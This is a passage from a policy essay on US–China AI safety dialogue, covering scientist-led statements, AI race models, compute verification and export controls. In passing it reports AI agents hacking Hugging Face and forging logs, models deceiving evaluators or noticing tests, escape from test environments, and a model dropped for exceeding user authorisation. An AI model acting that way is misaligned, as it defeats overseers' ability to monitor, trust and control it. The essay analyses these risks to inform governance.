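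CnAISDA's main announcement that summer was a new version of a set of voluntary safety commitments, which 22 Chinese companies had signed. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" without defining them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had just co-hosted IDAIS, published a framework with Concordia AI that set red lines for deception, self-replication and other dangers. These red lines are more useful than the commitments because engineers can test models against them, and the laboratory's researchers did so with 18 leading models.

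China's leaders have also started to use similar language. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. President Xi asked for much the same systems in July 2026, according to MIRI. By September, official technical guidance named models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The analyst Poe Zhao stressed in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express) that this guidance is not binding.

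Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have influenced China's leaders. They may be right, but Zheng Nanning, the engineer who briefed the Politburo, had signed none of the IDAIS statements. Three months after the briefing, he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control, so the leaders could have heard the argument from him. They could also have found it in published research, because American companies had been reporting deceptive behaviour in their own models.

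In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang made the stronger claim that many governments, including China's, had used the statements in writing their policies. He was praising a series he had helped to found, and he did not name any of the policies.

The public evidence shows that the scientists met, agreed on a text and presented it to powerful people. In July 2025 Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party chief and a member of the Politburo. The official summary attributes to the foreign guests the general remark that progress "must be balanced with safety". No published document shows a Chinese leader citing the scientists' argument as the reason for a decision. There is even less sign of influence in Washington. Two months after the London participants asked for a legal compact on testing, President Trump set up reviews that companies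 could decline.

### More names, fewer demands

The same scientists have also helped produce two documents with much wider support. The first is a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI, which governments requested at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. Reviewers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not from any Chinese AI developer.

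To keep its broad support, the report recommends no policies. The panel gave only technical feedback, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that the pace of progress left the next step up to policymakers. An adviser named on the report was willing to help describe the evidence, but did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

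The second document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, along with staff of several countries' AI safety institutes. The contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, three companies missing from the first four IDAIS statements, spoke only for themselves. The document lists no one from DeepSeek or the US government.

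The Singapore group agreed on what to study, such as how to test a model that can tell when it is being tested, and how to make an open model forget dangerous knowledge. It argued that agreement was possible because safety research is often in everyone's interest, and competitors can share much of it while giving up little or no advantage. IDAIS, by contrast, asked companies to delay products and submit to audits, which would cost them a great deal. The Singapore group also conceded that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. More research would not have helped in those cases, because the developers lacked a reason to use the methods they already had.

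Counting the IDAIS statements, the report and the Singapore paper as three separate agreements would be a mistake, because the same people were involved in all three. All four IDAIS founders sat on the Singapore steering committee. Bengio chaired the report, and Russell, Yao and Zhang were among its senior advisers. Lederberg made a similar mistake in Moscow in 1986, when he was reassured by an account that his colleague had already heard from the same doctors.

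### What the signatures show

One criticism of IDAIS is that its participants agreed before they arrived. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about human extinction, found "remarkable agreement" at the Beijing meeting. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement. In May 2023, months before the first meeting, Yi Zeng and other Chinese academics had joined a public warning about extinction from AI. By contrast, the Soviet delegates at Pugwash in 1964 rejected the American case against missile defences, so the two sides had a disagreement to resolve.

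If organisers invite 15 Chinese scientists who already fear losing control of AI, they can expect all 15 to sign the statement, whether 10% or 90% of their colleagues share that fear. The statements are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think, and weaker evidence of what the government thinks.

However, a meeting can be useful without changing anyone's mind. Singer and colleagues argue that invitations to international events made AI safety a more respectable subject in China. A scientist in the minority at home can point to Nobel and Turing Award winners who agree, and this support may have mattered more than anything participants learned from one another.

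Participants can also sign the same text while disagreeing about what it means. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in English and Chinese. The key recommendation in English is that states "commit to prevention efforts", while in the official Chinese translation they commit to working *together* on prevention. In English, the definition of a non-state actor covers criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies, while in Chinese it covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private firm that hacks on a government's orders is therefore a non-state actor only in the English version. Governments hire private hackers, so negotiators who started from this text would soon have to argue about the definition.

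The experts have also left the hardest choices for later. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that American and Chinese experts share a "very general understanding" of harmful uses and possible remedies. Dong, in the Tsinghua commentary *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, hopes scientists can settle what to test and what evidence to require, but says it would be naive to expect this to take the politics out of AI.

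The Beijing red line on cyberattacks applies only if an attack causes "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the signatories gave no figure for what counts as serious. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, one signatory could have said that the agents had crossed the line and another that the damage was too small to count, and both readings would have been consistent with the text.

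## When telling a rival more makes a race safer

People who organise talks between rivals usually assume that governments compete less dangerously when they know more about each other. Mathematical models of technology races support this only under some conditions. In the best-known model of an AI race, the race is safest when nobody has any idea who is ahead.

### A race in which safety costs speed

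*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

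A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one leads by *D*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The laggard can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it on average. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is worth about *s* − *D* to it. It gains by overtaking if *s* − *D* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that doesn't make overtaking worthwhile for the laggard, which is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *s*.

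With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 0.6. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. That would give it a 20 per cent chance of the whole prize, which is worth no more to it than the 40 per cent chance of half the prize that it has if it stays behind. If *e* is 0.25, with the same lead, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls to 0.2.

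### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three versions of the race. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, each knows every team's. For two teams with the highest possible enmity and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give a probability of disaster of zero in the first version, 33 per cent in the second and 42 per cent in the third.

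A team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but it knows that doing so would make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner has cut corners only when both teams are weak. When each team also knows the other's capability, two strong teams will cut corners too if they are evenly matched.

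Even in this model, openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. If *e* is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, a team can gain far more by skimping on safety than by being more capable. The risk is then 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information in such cases.

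In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described AI researchers as close to complete ignorance of their own position in the race, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard powerful AI would be to build. AI companies now test their models constantly and know much more about their own position. The realistic choice today is whether rivals should also know about each other's.

### When both sides are wrong

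The teams in this model may lack facts, but they never hold false beliefs like those of American analysts during the missile gap. Extending the example above can illustrate what false beliefs might do, though Armstrong and colleagues did not study this. The true lead is still 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, so the risk is 0.6 if both sides know the truth.

If both rivals wrongly think they are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. Telling them the truth lowers the probability of disaster to 0.6.

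If both sides think the lead is 0.5, the leader feels able to take full precautions. The laggard's safety is then half the leader's, according to a formula in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The real gap is so small that the laggard wins without expecting to, and the risk is 0.5. If both knew the real gap, the risk would rise to 0.6. The increase would be larger if the laggard had given up on winning and also taken full precautions, because the risk would otherwise have been zero.

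Correcting a smaller exaggeration makes the race safer. If both sides think the lead is 0.3, the laggard still wins by surprise, but with a safety of only 0.3, so learning the truth lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.6. With these numbers, learning the truth is harmful only when both sides think the lead is more than twice its real size.

In the missile gap, the country that was ahead thought it was behind. Suppose the leader believes it trails by 0.2 while its rival knows the truth. The leader then acts like a laggard, cuts its safety to 0.2 and wins, so the risk is 0.8. Both sides would do better if the leader knew the truth. But when both sides greatly overestimate the lead, the laggard gains from the mistake and has good reason not to correct it. Khrushchev encouraged the missile gap error even though it probably made his country less safe. He also wanted prestige and bargaining power, which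 the model leaves out.

It is hard to say which of these mistakes the United States and China are making about AI. China looks months behind when analysts compare models and much further behind when they count chips, so the same disclosure could make one official think the American lead is smaller than expected and another think it is larger.

### How much luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this so that a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20.

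This changes the result. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, and public information makes the race safer because states that learn they are far apart compete less. If small advantages are decisive, public information makes the race more dangerous because states that learn they are close cut corners to win. In the main example, with high enmity, the effect reverses at an *m* of about 6.

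A race can become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and they raced to build one. AI may be moving the same way if its progress now follows predictably from spending on chips and research. News that two countries are level would then become more dangerous.

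Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. That case seems closer to AI, since both American and Chinese companies are releasing models.

They illustrated the model with four historical cases. The space race represents close rivals who know each other's abilities, because Americans saw from Sputnik how far the Soviet Union had got and hurried to catch up. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which set off no race with its neighbours, represent close rivals who do not know each other's abilities. But one example of each situation is weak evidence. The missile race, their example of a large hidden gap, fits the model badly because the Americans were acting on a false belief, which the model does not allow for.

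### Hidden progress

A more recent model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), strongly supports openness. In it, two companies can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

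If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer a stable strategy, and both can settle into keeping pace with safety research. At risks in between, either outcome is stable, so a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the risk is constant once AI gets ahead of safety research, the risk needed to sustain restraint falls by four fifths when safety research speeds up from half to nine tenths of the maximum speed of AI development. But if AI is already too far ahead, the leader may keep racing anyway, because it would lose too much by waiting.

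In this middle range, restraint survives because each company knows that if it cheats, its rival will start racing. That threat is weaker if cheating stays hidden. Suppose a company can conceal a new model for four months, about as long as Anthropic held back Mythos, while safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. Racing in secret would then give it a lead of two months' full-speed work before its rival could respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint in this range collapses once the delay in detecting cheating passes a certain length.

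The newer model's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues mainly because its companies can respond to each other. In the older model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so learning about a rival can tempt it to cut corners but can never help it enforce a bargain. Jervis made a similar point about repeated play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Openness does not guarantee restraint, though, since two companies that expect each other to race may still race.

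Fudenberg and Koh model companies, and say only that they think their model might also apply to the United States and China. They suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on unreleased AI models. That could work between two American companies, but Beijing would have to trust an American evaluator's report, and Washington would want equally convincing evidence from inside Chinese labs.

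### An experiment with 338 players

People do not always behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers recruited online as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end.

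The winner received a large prize but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner in the 90 per cent group who had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds therefore faced a 30 per cent risk.

Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 players, and the clearest was imitation. When players were level with their opponent and had just played safe, their odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

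The evidence for the finding in the title is much weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to play unsafe next, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction, with those ahead taking more risks.

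All the players could see their opponent's last move and progress, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding them would have made the race safer. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides. Still, if governments imitate each other as these players did, a credible report that a rival is being careful could make the race safer, and a rumour that it is cutting corners could make it more dangerous.

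### What is safer to tell than the size of the lead

Telling a rival how far ahead you are can help or hurt, but the models suggest that some other messages are more reliably useful, such as what each side would do if it won. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Enmity depends partly on what a government expects its rival to do after winning, and unofficial contacts can sometimes correct mistakes about intentions.

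A promise could also lower enmity if the other side believed it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to the model a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In the earlier case, where the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the risk is 0.6. If both sides promise half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, enmity falls to 0.25 and the risk to 0.2. If they value those causes only 60 per cent as much, the risk is 0.36. Enforcement would be difficult because a developer rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to refuse, and a victorious government would be even harder to hold to its word.

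Scientists can also tell a rival how dangerous the technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which the states may consider much worse than losing the race. If both consider catastrophe bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it somewhat less, both may prefer a joint pause but worry that the other will cheat, as in Jervis's stag hunt, and reassurance can then help.

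Pausing also becomes easier when states are moderately unsure whether superintelligence can be built. A scientist who persuades a rival that AI might escape control therefore makes a pause more likely, but one who shows that superintelligence is close may make it less likely. The result depends heavily on how afraid governments are. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

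Sharing safety methods can help too. If a new method halves how much speed a team must give up for any level of safety, the leader in the example can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk again falls from 0.6 to 0.2. But some safety methods also make AI more capable. If the same method let the laggard halve the gap, the risk would go back up to 0.6.

According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The state that is ahead might also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The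 IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which it shares some discoveries and the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

### What experts can discuss

For anyone planning a meeting, the most practical guidance comes from Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss without helping a rival build dangerous AI or revealing how good their own country's AI is. The main distinctions they drew were these:

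| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | How to organise risk assessments and outside audits | Details that reveal a model's design or training data |
| Safety research | Detecting abnormal behaviour; keeping AI systems safe when they interact | Training methods that also make models more useful |
| Testing models | Whether a model could evade human control | Whether it could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks |
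| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI | When researchers should withhold results | How companies protect the files that contain their models |
| Government policy | Lessons from regulation; red lines; new international bodies | Dangers seen in unreleased models; a government's plans for AI |

Even a harmless-sounding remark can give something away. If a delegate mentions that a company has started testing whether its models can help with bioweapons, listeners may conclude that the models are now good enough to do so. They could be right, or the company could just be cautious. Observers may make the same guess when a company suddenly tightens its security.

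Guest and Williams were unsure whether such leaks would speed up a race. They suspected that governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them, because security agencies plan for the worst. If so, a leak might calm the race. But they noted that delegates may hint at impressive secret projects that nobody can check. They suggested debriefing participants afterwards to learn whether they had formed a distorted picture.

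They thought tests of whether a model can evade oversight were fairly safe to share, because it was hard to imagine a rival using that ability as a weapon. That judgement looks weaker now, because OpenAI's agents forged logs while hacking Hugging Face in 2026, and an attacker would find that skill very useful. Their advice to discuss how AI systems interact looks better than it did in 2024, because the hack involved hundreds of agents working together.

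Bucknall and colleagues are more wary of working together on tests. Testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and developers can use the same methods to improve it. Asking models to "think step by step" greatly raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Bucknall and colleagues also worry about shared computing equipment, because a partner could misuse it or hide a flaw in it.

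They thought rivals could work together more easily on common procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report. Writing these procedures mostly means recording what both sides already know. The new US–China incident channel needs procedures of this kind.

The other area they favoured was verification. But both judgements come from one side of the rivalry, since none of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings and has an interest in finding subjects to discuss.

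### Checking a rival's computing

Verification can reveal less than evaluation. An evaluator might try to discover what data a company used to train its model, while a verifier checks only whether the company's own statement about that data is true. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

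This suggests a way to get the benefit that Fudenberg and Koh describe with less of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues warn about. To keep a bargain going, each side needs to find out fairly quickly if the other is breaking it, but may not need to know how good the other's best model is.

Computing use is a promising target for checks because training a leading model ties up many chips. Suppose two governments agree that nobody will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. By the estimate given earlier, Huawei's data centre at Horinger would have to run full-time for about 36 days to reach that limit. By counting the chips, inspectors could therefore work out how soon the site could break the agreement, but not whether it had. They would also need to distinguish training from answering customers' questions, and to be sure that the company was not splitting the job among several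 sites.

The limit could be too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have stayed under it, so a country could obey the rule and still build some of the world's best AI. A lower limit would catch more models but require inspectors to watch many more data centres.

Engineers have proposed building the checks into the chips or attaching separate devices to them. The devices would have to resist tampering, and inspectors might also spot-check shipments of chips. Inspectors' visits could expose a data centre's security arrangements, and a country that helped design the devices might plant a secret flaw that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Designing it jointly would also give both governments more reason to trust the results.

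In April 2025 they described methods for checking computing use as "nascent". They reported more progress on testing models, where early trials suggested that an outsider could evaluate a model without the test questions leaking. The American and British AI safety institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 model together, and an international network of such institutes had run a pilot exercise using British and Singaporean software. These governments were friendly and did not have to worry much about a partner cheating.

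Before their governments had agreed to a test ban, American and Soviet scientists installed seismic stations near each other's test sites and showed that monitoring could work. Bucknall and colleagues mention a jointly run computing centre for AI safety research with checking equipment built in, which could serve the same purpose. Engineers from both countries could try to fool the equipment there, on machines that held neither side's secrets.

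## What the cases have in common, and which conditions AI meets

Cold War scientists were most successful when they could place instruments near what their governments disputed, as at Semipalatinsk. The biological weapons talks went worst, because the Americans relied on colleagues who had never seen the laboratories in question. In most other cases, success depended largely on whether the scientists could reach a leader who already wanted an agreement.

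| Case | Error at stake | Did the scientists know the secret facts? | Access to leaders | Could anyone measure it? | Political opening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1962–1963 | Whether a ban on underground tests needed many inspectors | They needed few secrets | Khrushchev cited their meeting | Yes, with seismographs | Both leaders wanted a ban | Their idea entered the talks, but the treaty left out underground tests |
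| Missile defence, 1964–1972 | What defences would do to the arms race | Some did, but shared little | Strong in Moscow | Only in part | Both governments wanted a deal by 1969 | A treaty, which the scientists may have helped to bring about |
| Seismic stations, 1986–1988 | Whether anyone could verify a test ban | They needed few secrets | Velikhov advised Gorbachev; the Americans reached Congress | Yes | Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests | Supporters in Congress gained an argument; American tests ended in 1992 |
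| Visits to Soviet weapons sites, 1987–1989 | What Soviet weapons could do | Some of the hosts did | Velikhov advised Gorbachev | Yes, at the sites they visited | Gorbachev wanted arms cuts | The visitors learned the truth about the lasers, but the Pentagon kept its estimate |
| Biological weapons, 1985–1989 | Whether the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty | Most did not | The Americans could brief their officials | Not until 1992 | Relations were improving, but the weapons work went on | The Americans believed a false story |
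| US–China nuclear talks, since 1988 | Each side's intentions and fears | Some did, but could not say | Officials took part, but Beijing rejected some advice | Rarely | China saw little reason to accept limits | Better understanding, with few known changes in policy |
| AI talks, since 2019 | What AI will do, and what each side intends | Few did | Better in Beijing than in Washington | In part | Official talks resumed in 2026 | Official statements use similar words, but nobody has shown influence |

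Being able to measure something explains these results better than the other conditions, but not completely. The Pentagon stood by its claim about the Soviet lasers even after scientists had seen them. Access to a leader was not enough either. Velikhov could talk to Gorbachev, yet the Soviet government still approved a large programme to match Star Wars. The political opening may have mattered most, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other conditions because some kind of opening existed in nearly every case.

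Six historical cases are too few to show which of the four conditions was responsible for the outcomes. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, so at least ten have no example. The cases are also not independent, because three took place under Gorbachev and several scientists took part in more than one.

### Why the evidence is weak

Pugwash is famous partly because treaties followed it, and researchers tend to study famous cases. Some comparative research includes only successes. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (2007) compared five unofficial efforts that succeeded in preparing hostile parties for official negotiations. Such a comparison can help explain how unofficial and official work fit together, but it cannot show how often the same methods fail.

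Successes are still worth studying because a few of them may account for most of the benefit. Unofficial talks are cheap. The Pentagon's 22 meetings with Chinese nuclear experts cost about $5 million in total, so if only one such series in 50 changed an important decision, each changed decision would cost $250 million, roughly the price of a few fighter jets. But this calculation holds only if the other 49 series do no harm, and the biological weapons talks did harm by giving a cover story the support of a Nobel laureate.

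Timing also makes unofficial talks look more effective than they are, because visas and money are easier to get when relations are improving, which is also when governments are more likely to sign agreements. Suppose there are 30 periods of improving relations and 70 of hostility, and agreements follow half of the improving periods and a tenth of the hostile ones, whether or not talks take place. If organisers hold talks in 24 of the improving periods but only 14 of the hostile ones, agreements will follow 35 per cent of the periods with talks and 14 per cent of those without.

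Talks do not always wait for relations to improve. Velikhov's committee formed in 1983, when relations were terrible. The results of talks mostly did wait, but participants' memoirs are a poor guide to the order of events. Two Americans remembered persuading Millionshchikov about missile defence in 1964, but the minutes from 1967 do not fully match their account. Some successes may also have gone unrecorded, because when a scientist quietly talks a government out of a mistake, neither has much reason to publish the fact.

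The closest thing to a statistical test concerns mediation, in which an outsider tries to settle a conflict between two other parties. *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Bohmelt, 2010) was the first large statistical comparison of official and unofficial mediators. Official mediators tended to be the most effective because they had more leverage and resources, but official and unofficial efforts together could do better than either alone. Mediators do not choose conflicts at random, so the analysis also had to estimate which conflicts attract them.

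Pugwash had no outside mediator, and its members were trying to slow an arms race, so the finding may not apply to it. If it does, it suggests that unofficial talks work best alongside official ones. That would be mildly encouraging for AI, because the American and Chinese governments now have a dialogue that experts can inform.

### What Chinese AI engineers may do

Companies hold the most important facts about frontier AI, such as what an unreleased model can do and how its developers trained it. Their employees usually sign contracts to keep these facts secret. This secrecy is in some ways less restrictive than nuclear secrecy, because a company can decide to publish, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in late 2026 with their records of how well their models predict text. But an employee who talks without permission still risks being sued and losing their career.

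China has also added travel restrictions. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By May 2026 some people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. Officials decide whom to restrict based on how important they think each person is to the country, so even a junior researcher with rare knowledge could be restricted.

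In September the government began to require the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval as well, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported.

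These measures do not cut Chinese engineers off completely, because foreigners can still travel to China. The IDAIS scientists have met in Beijing and Shanghai, and American nuclear scientists held most of their later workshops in China for the same reason. But the engineers allowed to travel abroad will be those whose trips Beijing considers useful or harmless, much like the Soviet delegates at Pugwash.

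### What American law allows

Under American export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as exporting it, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. The rules generally leave out published research, so scientists from any country can discuss a paper. But the rules may apply if someone answers a question with technical details that aren't in the paper.

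In June 2026 the US government suddenly extended such controls to AI models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order included the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

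Fable 5 returned worldwide after about two weeks of negotiation, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the more powerful product, returned only to US-based organisations that the government had approved, Newsday (2026) reported. By November the limits had loosened. *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that an Indian software company said it had obtained the newer version, which Anthropic offers to organisations it has verified.

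The June order was not aimed at scientific meetings and did not single out China. Kerry (2026), who ran the Commerce Department for a time under President Obama, complained in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that it treated allies as adversaries. But a company lawyer who remembers the order will probably be slow to approve a joint experiment with a Chinese laboratory. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies could face the same problem if their foreign employees, or even their automated systems, used a controlled model.

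In November the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips (BIS 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to sell such chips to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a certain amount of computing power, which VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also covers related software and technology, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some experts have suggested a jointly run computing centre for safety research. Under this rule, the centre might need a licence if a Chinese company took part, unless it stayed small.

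Visa rules affect contacts more slowly. In July the United States limited student visas to four years, and China hinted at retaliation (Chen 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). American consular officials also check what skilled workers, students and exchange visitors have posted online. According to Business Today's *US adds 3 new groups to online background vetting from October 1*, a $100,000 fee for employers hiring certain skilled workers will last until September 2027. These rules need not stop a professor from attending a three-day meeting, but they will make it harder for young researchers to spend years in the same laboratory, which is how many scientists learn whose word they can trust.

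For now, the two research communities are closely connected. The Carnegie Endowment followed the careers of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers, and the Ukrainian news site 24tv reports that 87 of them were still at American institutions six years later, including 41 at companies and 40 who were professors. Soviet and American weapons designers had no similar connection. These researchers could explain each country to the other, but they would be the first to come under suspicion if relations got worse, as Chinese American scientists did after the Cox report.

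### What outsiders can measure

Nuclear inspectors can often use a detector to settle a dispute. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this example with AI. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do by examining its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

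Testing a model's behaviour is the obvious alternative, and open-weight models make this easier than any check available to the Cold War scientists. Testing works less well when the model notices it is being tested. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of noticing tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

Chips are easier to count. A new United Nations scientific panel estimates in its first report that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (summarised in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). These figures give some indication of what each country could build but very little of what it has built, because satellite photographs don't show improvements in algorithms.

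AI therefore meets the measurement condition for released models and large data centres, but not for secret models or for what governments plan to do with them. Everyone in the missile gap debate agreed on what a missile was, but two officials with perfect information about a Chinese model could still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

### Access, common fears and time

In the West, company executives now have better access to leaders than the professors do. France invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2026. Executives also know many of the secret facts, so they meet two of the conditions that the IDAIS scientists have struggled to meet in Washington. But they have an enormous amount of money at stake. In November OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and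 Anthropic was days from listing its shares, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A leader who hears from an executive that a rival is catching up, or that a limit is unworkable, has good reason to wonder whether the claim serves the company's interests.

Companies can have commercial reasons to develop AI more slowly. Both companies had said that pacing development would make sense, and OpenAI had scrapped one model in September because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. But a company that slows down for its own reasons may still be unwilling to explain its methods to a Chinese competitor.

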